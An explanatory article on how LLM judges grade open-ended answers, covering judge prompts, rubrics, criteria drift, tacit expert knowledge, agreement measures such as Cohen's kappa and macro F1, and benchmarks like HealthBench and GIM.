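# LLM judges and expert knowledge: why a judge prompt cannot list every acceptable answer

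## What an LLM judge does and what it is given to read

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers by following written instructions. Most of the answers come from other language models, though researchers have also tried LLM judges on students' exams and essays. Developers use LLM judges where a program cannot check an answer by exact matching, as with summaries, legal opinions or medical advice. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls LLM judging the default approach for evaluating generated text at scale.

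An expert who grades the same answers uses more than the instructions. A chemist or a lawyer will recognise a correct answer that nobody listed and catch an error in a fluent one, often without having written down how. They may or may not be able to put this implicit knowledge into words. An LLM judge has only the text it is given and what the model learned in training. The difference shows most on edge cases, where the written criteria do not clearly determine the grade.

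### From prompt to verdict

The judge prompt is everything the judge receives except the answer being graded. It normally contains the question and some grading instructions. It may also contain criteria (written conditions that the judge checks the answer against), a rubric (a set of criteria, often with points), a reference answer that the prompt's author knows to be acceptable, and a few examples with their grades. A program inserts the answer into the prompt and sends both to the model. The model usually writes a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed form, which the program extracts. The model starts again from the same prompt for each answer, so it doesn't gain a sense of the whole batch as a human examiner does.

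*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three formats: comparing two answers, rating one answer on a numeric scale, and giving a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for the two older formats. The comparison prompt gives the model a question and two answers and asks it to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, without defining them. The model must explain its judgment and then choose A, B or a tie. The prompt also tells the model not to let the order of the answers affect its decision, but GPT-4 did not reliably follow this instruction. When the researchers swapped two similar answers, its verdict was consistent only 65% of the time.

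Their prompt for single answers asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Grading an answer on its own requires judgments that a comparison can avoid. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which concerns the grading of students' mathematics, points to handling missing intermediate steps and deciding on partial credit. A comparison doesn't show whether an answer should pass, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that pairwise judging, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams.

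Criterion-by-criterion judging breaks the grade into parts. In the software that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, the model receives one criterion per request, so that its impression of one quality is less likely to colour its view of another. It replies that the answer meets the criterion, does not meet it, or gives too little to assess, and adds a reason of a sentence or two. The program then computes

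score = (weights of the criteria met − penalties) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points and a penalty of 2 for dangerous advice. An answer that meets the two larger criteria but also contains the dangerous advice scores (3 + 2 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.5. An answer that does something valuable which no criterion mentions earns nothing for it. Other graders show the model the whole rubric at once and ask for all the verdicts together, but the arithmetic has the same blind spot.

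### An example with three answers

In an invented example, an LLM judge grades three answers to the question of how to tell that a lean chicken breast is safe to eat. The reference answer is "It is safe once the thickest part reaches 165°F", and the prompt instructs the judge to pass answers that agree with it.

| Answer | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|
| A. "Put a thermometer in the thickest part and wait until it shows 74°C." | Accept |
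| B. "Keep the centre at 145°F for ten minutes." | Accept |
| C. "Safety depends on time as well as temperature. At 145°F, a holding time of four minutes achieves the necessary reduction in Salmonella." | Reject |

The reference answer follows the usual advice. Always Food Safe's *Recommended Safe Minimum Internal Cooking Temperatures* gives 165°F for poultry, with no meaningful holding time. But lower temperatures also work if the cook holds them for long enough. According to RiverStone Health's *Time and Temperature Tables for Cooking Poultry*, chicken with 2% fat needs 8.6 minutes at 145°F for a ten-million-fold reduction in Salmonella, so answer B is right. The four minutes in answer C match the guidance for beef in *Appendix A and Compliance Guidelines*, from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). This mistake is realistic, since FSIS's *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking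 Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* reports that some processors were applying the meat column to poultry.

A judge can grade answer A from the prompt alone, after converting from Celsius. B and C both give a temperature below the reference and add a holding time, but nothing in the prompt shows whether ten minutes or four is long enough. A judge that reads the reference strictly will fail both because of the temperature, which is the right verdict on C for the wrong reason. A lenient judge that knows time can make up for temperature, but not how much time chicken needs, will pass both. To grade both correctly, the judge has to recall the poultry figures from its training and also decide that the reference answer was not meant as the only acceptable one.

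Judge models sometimes set the reference answer aside, though not always when the prompt writer would want them to. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studied references that contradicted what the judge model had learned in training, and found that judges tended to follow their training instead of the reference. These failures diminished when the researchers substituted a reference that matched what the model had learned.

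Answers like C also occur in real grading. In a Polish study that *SoK* summarises, an LLM judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam in public-procurement law. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the exam committee had failed all three with 8 to 37 points. The original study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), quotes the assessment that one polished submission had "invented a problem not present in the case". Three submissions are too few to give an error rate, but gaps of at least 48 points on each are hard to explain as a difference in strictness.

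### Three ways knowledge can be missing

Sometimes the model lacks a fact it needs. A judge that never learned the holding times for chicken cannot tell B from C, however carefully it reads, unless the prompt includes them.

In other cases the model has the knowledge but does not apply it. Zheng and colleagues give a bookstore problem whose answer is $280. GPT-4 solved it correctly when asked directly. As a judge, given answers of $115 and $295 to compare, it wrote out the right three amounts, added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. The researchers also tested the judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but in many cases it still copied the mistake from the answers it was grading. When the researchers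 had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and included its solution in the prompt as the reference answer, the failures fell to 3. Since GPT-4 wrote that solution itself, it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

The remaining possibility is an unstated convention, a grading habit that human raters share but the judge prompt omits. A model can know the subject perfectly and still not know the habit. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces comments on a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. One examiner gave it minimal credit because of the omission, while the other accepted that the provision was implicit in the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro also noticed the missing citation, and placed the answer in the tier for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning. The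 judge evidently knew the law, but the law doesn't specify whether examiners need to see the section named. The two examiners disagreed about this, so it was hardly a settled habit between them either.

A larger comparison hints that raters do share some conventions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three LLM judges criteria for rating learners' English essays. Human raters chose level 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, but none of the LLM judges did so in more than 4.2%. The researchers suspect that the raters followed habits the written criteria don't mention, but they inferred these habits afterwards from the judges' errors and call the explanation exploratory. Perplexity's Decider, a classifier-like model given the same criteria, matched the human labels in 51.0% of cases, about as often as the raters matched one another (51.4%). This result counts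 against the explanation because it may mean that the written criteria were sufficient, though the Decider may instead have learned the habits in training.

When an LLM judge disagrees with a dietitian or a psychologist, it may lack a fact, fail to use information it has, or lack a convention the expert follows. The prompt's author can add a missing fact or change the procedure so that the judge uses what it has. A missing convention has to come from someone who follows it and notices that they do. The disagreement alone does not show which repair would help.

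### Measuring agreement with experts

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It doesn't distinguish between wrongly failing an answer and wrongly passing one, so it helps to count these errors separately. A judge makes a false rejection when it fails an answer that experts accept, like B under a strict reading, and a false acceptance when it passes an answer that experts reject, like C under a lenient one.

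Suppose an expert and a judge grade 100 answers as follows.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 10 |

The judge and the expert agree on 80 of the 100 answers, but the judge passed half of the 20 answers that the expert rejected. The agreement rate is high mainly because most of the answers were acceptable. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with this expert 80% of the time.

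Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if the two graders kept their overall pass rates but handed out passes independently of each other:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here each grader accepts 80 answers in 100. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. The judge that passes everything would get 0. Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so comparisons between datasets need care, and the familiar labels for its ranges ("fair", "moderate" and so on) are based on opinion.

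Real judges can be much more lopsided than this one. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and found 88.3% agreement. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of those the raters accepted. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, or about 3% of those the raters rejected. As an example of disagreement, the study gives answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and the legal documents at hand, so the figures do not measure agreement with practising lawyers.

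Overall figures do not measure the judge's accuracy on edge cases separately. If 5 answers in 100 use an unusual approach and the judge gets all 5 wrong and everything else right, the agreement rate is still 95%.

### How LLM judges spread

Human grading is slow and expensive, and by 2023 chat assistants were producing open-ended answers that older automatic measures, based on overlap with a reference text, could not grade. Zheng and colleagues proposed using strong language models instead and tested them against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 general chat questions. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties and inconsistent verdicts lowers those figures to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with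 one another, but the often-repeated "over 80%" describes only the clearer cases, on questions that seldom needed a specialist.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets of human judgments, usually giving the models the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 on the datasets with categorical verdicts. It was 0.84 on a test of instruction following and −0.24 on one of conversational safety. Refusals partly explain the low safety score, because the researchers replaced unusable replies with random ones. Where people had graded on a scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. The models tested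 are now at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The researchers' advice to check a judge against human verdicts on the particular task before relying on it does not depend on those scores.

There are four main views on why LLM judges and experts disagree. One is that nobody can write complete grading criteria in advance, partly because of criteria drift, which means that people's criteria change as they grade more outputs. A more optimistic view is that experts can write down enough of what they know for a judge to grade well. Others expect more capable models to supply whatever the prompt leaves out. Finally, some think much of this disagreement comes from experts disagreeing with each other, which no prompt or model could remove.

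## The view that acceptable answers cannot be listed in advance

Supporters of this view argue that someone writing a judge prompt for an open-ended question could not write complete criteria, even with expert knowledge and plenty of time. Their reason is that some of what makes an answer good or bad becomes clear only when someone reads it.

### Teachers, tacit knowledge and vehicles in the park

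University teachers faced this problem long before language models graded anything. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, discusses tasks with no single correct answer, such as essays and projects, which teachers often mark against criteria given to students beforehand. Experienced markers form an impression of the whole work while noting particular strengths and faults, and that impression doesn't always fit the criteria. A brilliant essay may not excel on every criterion, and an essay that does well on all of them may still be mediocre. Sometimes the marker can trace the mismatch to a quality that matters a great deal in that essay but isn't on the list, which Sadler calls an emergent criterion. The marker can't openly use it, because giving students a fixed list in effect promises them that nothing else will count. Some markers adjust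 the scores on the listed criteria until the total gives the grade they think the work deserves.

Sadler attributes the mismatch partly to the lists being too short. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but a collection drawn from such lists had more than 50 and was still not exhaustive. Adding up points also means that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on any other, and the total ignores how qualities work in combination, although even six criteria form 15 pairs. The scoring formula that Rao and Callison-Burch describe is also a weighted sum, so it would have these problems even if the list were complete.

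Some criteria may also be impossible to put into words. Sadler draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. On Sadler's account, people acquire such knowledge through experience and pass it on by sharing experiences, so a written description cannot replace it. If some of an examiner's standards are tacit, interviewing the examiner will not get them into a judge prompt. Experts could write down much of their other implicit knowledge but have never needed to.

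The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a related limit in written rules. He used the phrase "open texture" to describe how a general rule has clear cases at its centre and doubtful ones at its edges. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, mention the harder case of an ambulance. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so someone has to decide what the rule should mean when an unforeseen case arises. An exception for emergency vehicles would settle the ambulance case, but not whether a doctor may drive her own car through the park to reach a patient.

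### The argument in steps

Applied to LLM judges, these ideas give the following argument.

1. A judge prompt contains a limited number of criteria, examples and reference answers, and its author writes them before the judge grades anything.
2. On an open-ended task, an answer can be good or bad in ways the author did not list. The author may have left something out to keep the list short, may be unable to put it into words, or may never have thought of it.
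3. The criteria in the prompt contain general words such as "clear" or "harmful", and these words do not settle every unusual case.
4. The author can read some answers and improve the prompt, but the improvements respond to those answers, and later ones will be different.
5. So for any prompt there will be answers whose proper grade does not follow from it.
6. The judge has to return a verdict on these answers too, and it will do so on some basis that the author did not choose.

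Much of this depends on how people actually arrive at their criteria, which researchers can observe.

### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They had built EvalGen, a tool for people who need automatic checks on a language model's output. EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the user can edit, and to write several candidate checks for each criterion. A check is either a short program or a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match these grades.

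The researchers recruited nine practitioners through Twitter to try the tool, all of whom had experience building products on language models. The task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the outputs, and each participant had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks while thinking aloud. Three participants changed the prompt, one so much that the task became sentiment analysis.

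Participants added new criteria as they graded, when they noticed new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues saw both kinds of drift in the same five people. Two of the five required extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they marked an output as bad if even one entity was not. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

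These changes would cause opposite errors in an LLM judge. If the author writes the prompt before noticing a certain fault, the judge may pass outputs that contain it, which are false acceptances by the author's later standard. If the prompt still requires every entity to be a proper noun, the judge will falsely reject outputs the author has since decided to accept.

The hashtag example concerns wording. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags as entities. When a tweet contained #Nike, one participant did not want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which was code that looked for the # character. The check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. This shows two people using one criterion with opposite verdicts in mind, though it is not evidence about how LLM judges read criteria,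 because the check was a program. The first participant reached the stricter reading only after grading several outputs, so Shankar and colleagues also consider this a case of drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was rethinking the same criterion.

Looking at outputs beforehand did not necessarily prevent drift. Two participants graded between 5 and 10 outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them was still among the five who kept changing their criteria. Recorded grades also did not always reflect participants' current opinions. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Testing a judge against those grades would penalise it for agreeing with the participant's actual opinion.

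Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They doubt that another hour or two would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep the law from ever being fully settled. *RubricCraft* (2026), which keeps the judge fixed and audits its written criteria, names their EvalGen as its closest precedent.

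### What experts write before they see an answer

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for drift among subject experts. They recruited five registered dietitians, with an average of twelve years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, with an average of eight. They also recruited ten lay users, five who had received dietary advice and five who had received help with mathematics. Each participant wrote criteria for three scenarios in one field. The nutrition scenarios covered breakfast, Crohn's disease and weight loss, and the mathematics scenarios covered giving hints, correcting errors and explaining a concept.

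Participants first saw only the prompt that an LLM would receive and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three LLM-written responses and added or revised criteria. Five LLMs (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude 3.5) went through the same two stages with minimal instructions.

| Who wrote the criteria | What they concentrated on | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
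| Dietitians and teachers | Nutritional limits, diets to avoid, a student's exact mistake | Visual layout, until they had read responses |
| Lay users | Plain language, cost, clear steps, layout | Diet safety, and the correctness of mathematical concepts and terms |
| LLMs | Whether the response did what the prompt asked | Specific thresholds and teaching strategies, and any faults or gaps in the responses they read |

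The experts could write many criteria after reading only the prompt, a stage that typically took them about ten minutes per scenario. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and targets for protein and fibre, and worked out acceptable calorie deficits. Teachers specified the solution strategies that a good hint should mention. This counts against the view that criteria emerge from grading, because the experts could largely state their most specialised knowledge before they had anything to grade.

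The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a response was understandable until they had read some responses, and then they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The averages for all categories add up to about 22 criteria per dietitian before reading and 26 afterwards, though the later figure includes revisions of earlier criteria. Some of the additions were about substance. After reading a response that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, one dietitian added a criterion excluding both. Another read a response that called a product's added sugar "likely high" and added a requirement that the response say "high" if the amount exceeded 20% of the daily value.

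The LLMs tended to turn what they had just read into criteria. One of them added a requirement to identify a cereal's high sugar content only after reading a response that did so, whereas a dietitian had asked for the sugar content from the start. Szymanski and colleagues warn that this may build a response's mistakes into the criteria. The models wrote their criteria in August 2024 without special prompting, so current models may well do better.

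Reading the same responses also made the three groups' criteria more alike, often because all three groups drew criteria from features already in the responses. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether the change was drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, then bringing them back to review outputs if the budget allows. Shankar and colleagues recommend refining criteria while grading outputs.

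The two recommendations reflect different ideas of why a grader changes a criterion. The grader may have noticed something about quality that the original criterion missed. Or the outputs may have shifted the grader's expectations, in which case the original criterion may have been better. Either explanation fits the proper-noun example. The two participants may have realised that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may have got used to a model that wasn't doing what they wanted.

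Other studies give some reason to be cautious about treating drift as learning. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds and became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily judging more accurately. Some associated credibility with the number of sources cited, whether or not the sources were genuine or relevant. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) removes drift from its results. Participants rated research ideas in two waves, with one control idea included in both. If someone's rating of the control idea rose by a point, the researchers took a point off that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. Otherwise an apparent improvement in the AI's ideas might have come from a change in the raters.

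### When a criterion has several readings

Even if a prompt's criteria were complete, the judge would still have to interpret their wording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a model interprets a word with several legitimate meanings as having just one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it. They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, while "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. A prompt that specifies emotional harm removes that ambiguity, but the judge must still decide how distressing an answer has to be to count as harmful.

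Their example is an LLM judge that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. Its rubric contains phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. The LLM judge has to interpret these phrases somehow to give a score, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell which interpretation it used. A simpler example is an insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to a language model, which gave an unqualified yes, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. An ordinary judgment would have discussed the competing definitions and defended a choice between them, giving the losing side reasoning to challenge on appeal.

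Human graders also have to choose a reading, as the two Thai bar examiners did when they disagreed about an answer that never named the decisive provision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for worrying more about models. A single model can apply its reading to an enormous number of cases, people often take its polished output as final, and they usually have no procedure for challenging it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful and that this is frequently harmless. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not estimate how often a judge's reading differs from the one the prompt's author intended.

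Whether a judge reveals its choice of interpretation depends partly on the reply format. A judge that may only answer yes or no cannot report that a criterion could be read in two ways. Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows a third reply, but it is for answers that give too little to assess, not for unclear criteria. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest letting models present several interpretations side by side. This would make the choice visible, but someone would still have to decide which interpretation to use.

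### Does an incomplete list matter?

This evidence shows that particular lists were incomplete, but not that no list could be good enough. Even if every possible prompt leads the judge to misgrade some answers, how much this matters depends on the error rate. A developer comparing two chatbots can probably ignore one misgraded answer in a thousand, but one in five would be a serious problem. The argument in steps is compatible with either rate, and none of these studies measures the actual rate. Shankar and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 outputs would have received a different grade under the revised criteria. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether anyone's criteria produced more reliable scores. Sadler developed his observations in conversations with academics and gives no figures for how often the anomalies occur.

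Sadler proposes a test for whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding work that does not excel on all the criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them but not good. For an LLM judge, this means the criteria should cause neither false rejections nor false acceptances. He calls the test stringent and accepts that a list may pass it to varying degrees. He also leaves out some technical tasks, such as devising a solution strategy for a class of problems, where quality depends only on whether the work is effective, efficient and robust. The criteria for these tasks can be complete, however inventive the solution.

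Criteria also don't have to list answers. Nobody could list every safe combination of time and temperature for cooking chicken, but one condition covers them all. The prompt could tell the judge to accept any combination that achieves a ten-million-fold reduction in Salmonella, and include the table of holding times. The judge could then pass an answer that holds the chicken at 145°F for ten minutes and fail one that holds it there for four, even though the prompt's author had thought of neither.

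This works because food scientists have agreed on a measurable condition. Dietary advice is harder, because the dietitian who excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling by name will need another criterion when a response recommends some other unsuitable diet. She could instead exclude any diet people cannot safely keep up, which would cover diets she has never heard of, but then the judge has to decide which diets those are. More general criteria cover more of the cases their author did not foresee, but they also leave more of the decision to the judge. The view is strongest for tasks where no table settles the matter.

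Shankar and colleagues have less support for their claim that revision never ends. Even if it never does, it may still be worth doing. *RubricCraft* cites EvalPlus, a programming benchmark that used 80 times more tests and caught wrong programs that had previously gone undetected, which changed the ranking of models. People's criteria might also change a lot over the first 20 outputs and hardly at all after 200. A 40-minute session is too short to show whether they do, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had too little time for many rounds of revision.

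The choice of task also limits the drift study. Its participants were experienced programmers, but extracting entities from tweets is not a specialist field, and the researchers had supplied the task. People new to a task may still be working out what they want from it. A dietitian with twelve years' practice has had time to settle many of her standards, as the criteria written from the prompt alone suggest. Her later additions show that experience had not settled all of them, although the study that included her had only five dietitians and five teachers.

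Tacit knowledge is harder to assess. An expert's failure to explain a standard doesn't prove that it can't be explained, because a better question might draw it out. When a marker's overall impression conflicts with the criteria, the impression may be wrong. Sadler acknowledges that overall grades are distorted by fatigue, the quality of the work marked just before, and what the marker knows about the student. He also says there is no independent way to check a teacher's judgment of quality, so he cannot show that a marker with an unexplained impression has detected something real in a given case. He still argues that a careful overall judgment can take in more than a fixed list.

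A more modest claim holds despite these objections. Someone who writes criteria for an open-ended task without reading any answers should expect to want changes afterwards, as five of the nine practitioners did and as the dietitians and teachers did in their own fields. Some changes will be improvements, but others will be reactions to the particular answers, so a revised criterion needs checking on answers that did not prompt the revision. Where experts have no agreed condition to write down, some verdicts will also depend on how the judge interprets a general word. Most verdicts may still be right, and expert-written rubrics may still make the remaining errors rare.

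## The view that experts can write down enough of what they know

Supporters of this view accept that one general judge prompt cannot cover every question, so they want experts to write a separate rubric for each one. An instruction to reward accurate and safe medical advice doesn't specify what to look for in an answer about a missed dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A physician who has read the question can write down in a few lines what a good answer has to contain and which mistake would be dangerous.

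The judge then only has to check whether the answer tells the patient to double the next dose, which takes much less medical knowledge than deciding whether the answer is good medicine. A rubric can also put an unstated convention in writing. The Thai bar examiners, for example, could have agreed on a criterion for whether an answer must name the decisive section. As with the holding times for chicken, the rubric can describe what acceptable answers share instead of listing them, and it can identify the errors that should count against an answer. The dietitians and teachers in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote many specialised criteria before reading any answers, so at least some of this knowledge is easy to collect.

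### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and its rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria. GPT-4.1 judges the replies.

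In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. One adds 7 points if the answer "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and another subtracts 8 if the answer recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in their sample described content to avoid. The score is the net points earned divided by the sum of the positive points, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's software.

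Suppose someone who takes warfarin has a cold, forgot yesterday's tablet and asks whether to take leftover antibiotics. A rubric invented for this question could combine the two real criteria with two new ones.

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Met | Met |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or clinic about the missed dose | +5 | Met | Not met |
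| Warns that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose of warfarin | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 16 = 0.19 |

An answer that only recommended the double dose would score −0.5. HealthBench allows negative scores for single answers and limits only the averages to between 0 and 1.

Agnoli and colleagues' results include some of the best evidence for writing criteria question by question. Some HealthBench rubrics contain a general criterion that the answer has no factual errors, and 93.4% of the overviews graded on it passed. For 2,065 overviews, physicians had also named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to watch for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. GPT-4.1 found at least one of the named claims in 22.2% of these overviews, and even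 in 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check. GPT-4.1 had graded both criteria, so what it caught depended on what the physicians had told it to look for. No physician confirmed these particular verdicts, and some of them may be mistaken.

### Comparing the judge with physicians

OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. OpenAI used them to measure GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians by macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though one is much more common. For each of the two verdicts,

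F1 = 2 × (times both graders gave it) ÷ (times the judge gave it + times the physician gave it)

and macro F1 is the average of the two results. The invented judge in the first section, which agreed with an expert on 80 of 100 answers but passed half of those the expert rejected, has an F1 of 0.875 for accepting and 0.5 for rejecting, so its macro F1 is 0.69. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, only slightly better.

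Physicians do not agree with one another much more closely than that. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found a less favourable result on 52 cases that overlap with OpenAI's data, where its LLM judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians and physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The second sample is small, so the safest reading is that these judges are close to physicians' own level of agreement, which is modest.

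The comparison also leaves out the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single questions, which are the part of the method that matters most here. The physicians' verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, general conditions that HealthBench applies to many conversations. The question-specific criteria may be easier for a judge to apply, because deciding whether an answer mentions viral infections takes less interpretation than deciding whether it contains any factual error, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show this.

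OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with physician-written rubrics, and a score adjusted for length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

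Physicians did even worse on *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, then had physicians answer 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the criteria on average. Most of the physicians who answered or graded were residents, but inexperience seems unlikely to explain such a low score. The criteria probably include many things that a competent doctor would consider optional or leave for a later conversation.

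Scores can still be used to compare two models, as long as better answers tend to meet the extra criteria, but they are hard to use for judging a single answer. With a pass mark of 50%, the judge would fail the average physician on *ClinConsensus* even if it checked every criterion perfectly. *ClinConsensus* therefore sets its threshold at 10 criteria out of 30, the physicians' average.

### Writing criteria that a judge can check

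The method depends on criteria that leave the judge little to decide. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, published the rules their authors followed for a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have rubrics. Under these rules, criteria should be easy to verify, clear, atomic (testing one thing each), self-contained (usable by the judge without a reference answer) and mutually exclusive. The guidelines give examples of the last four.

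| Rule | Poor criterion | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and specific | The response is clearly formatted | Uses a bullet-point list |
| Atomic | Names Ares as the god of war and gives his parents | One criterion for the name, another for the parents |
| Self-contained | Calculates the length of side AB | Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters |
| Mutually exclusive | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob" | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry was the killer" |

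In the last row, an answer that misidentified the victim would lose both points under the poor pair. Another rule is that a rubric should cover the ideal response fully enough for a reader to reconstruct it. The team also tried the rubrics on several judge models and rewrote criteria that repeatedly led to uncertain judgments.

Five LLM judges gave similar scores on the finished benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.919 between pairs. The most lenient judge still scored answers up to 8.2 percentage points higher than the strictest. High agreement suggests that the criteria are worded clearly, but the judges could also agree when applying a wrong criterion.

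One of GIM's problems shows how that could happen. A traveller who weighs 60 kg has to ferry a wolf and a goat (10 kg each) and a cabbage and a dove (1 kg each) across a river on a raft that carries 70 kg. Holding the dove takes 5 kg off the load, and the goat must not be alone with the wolf or the cabbage. The answer is three crossings. One criterion requires the solver to demonstrate them by taking either the goat or the other three across first, returning alone, and fetching the rest. But the traveller could also cross with the goat and the dove, come back holding the dove, and then take the wolf, the cabbage and the dove. The heaviest load is 60 + 10 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 67 kg, so this route works, but a judge that applies the criterion literally would reject it. Experts wrote this rubric, and every problem went through two rounds of review. A criterion that accepted any three crossings within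 the rules would have covered the missing route, but the judge would then have had to check for itself whether each solution followed the rules.

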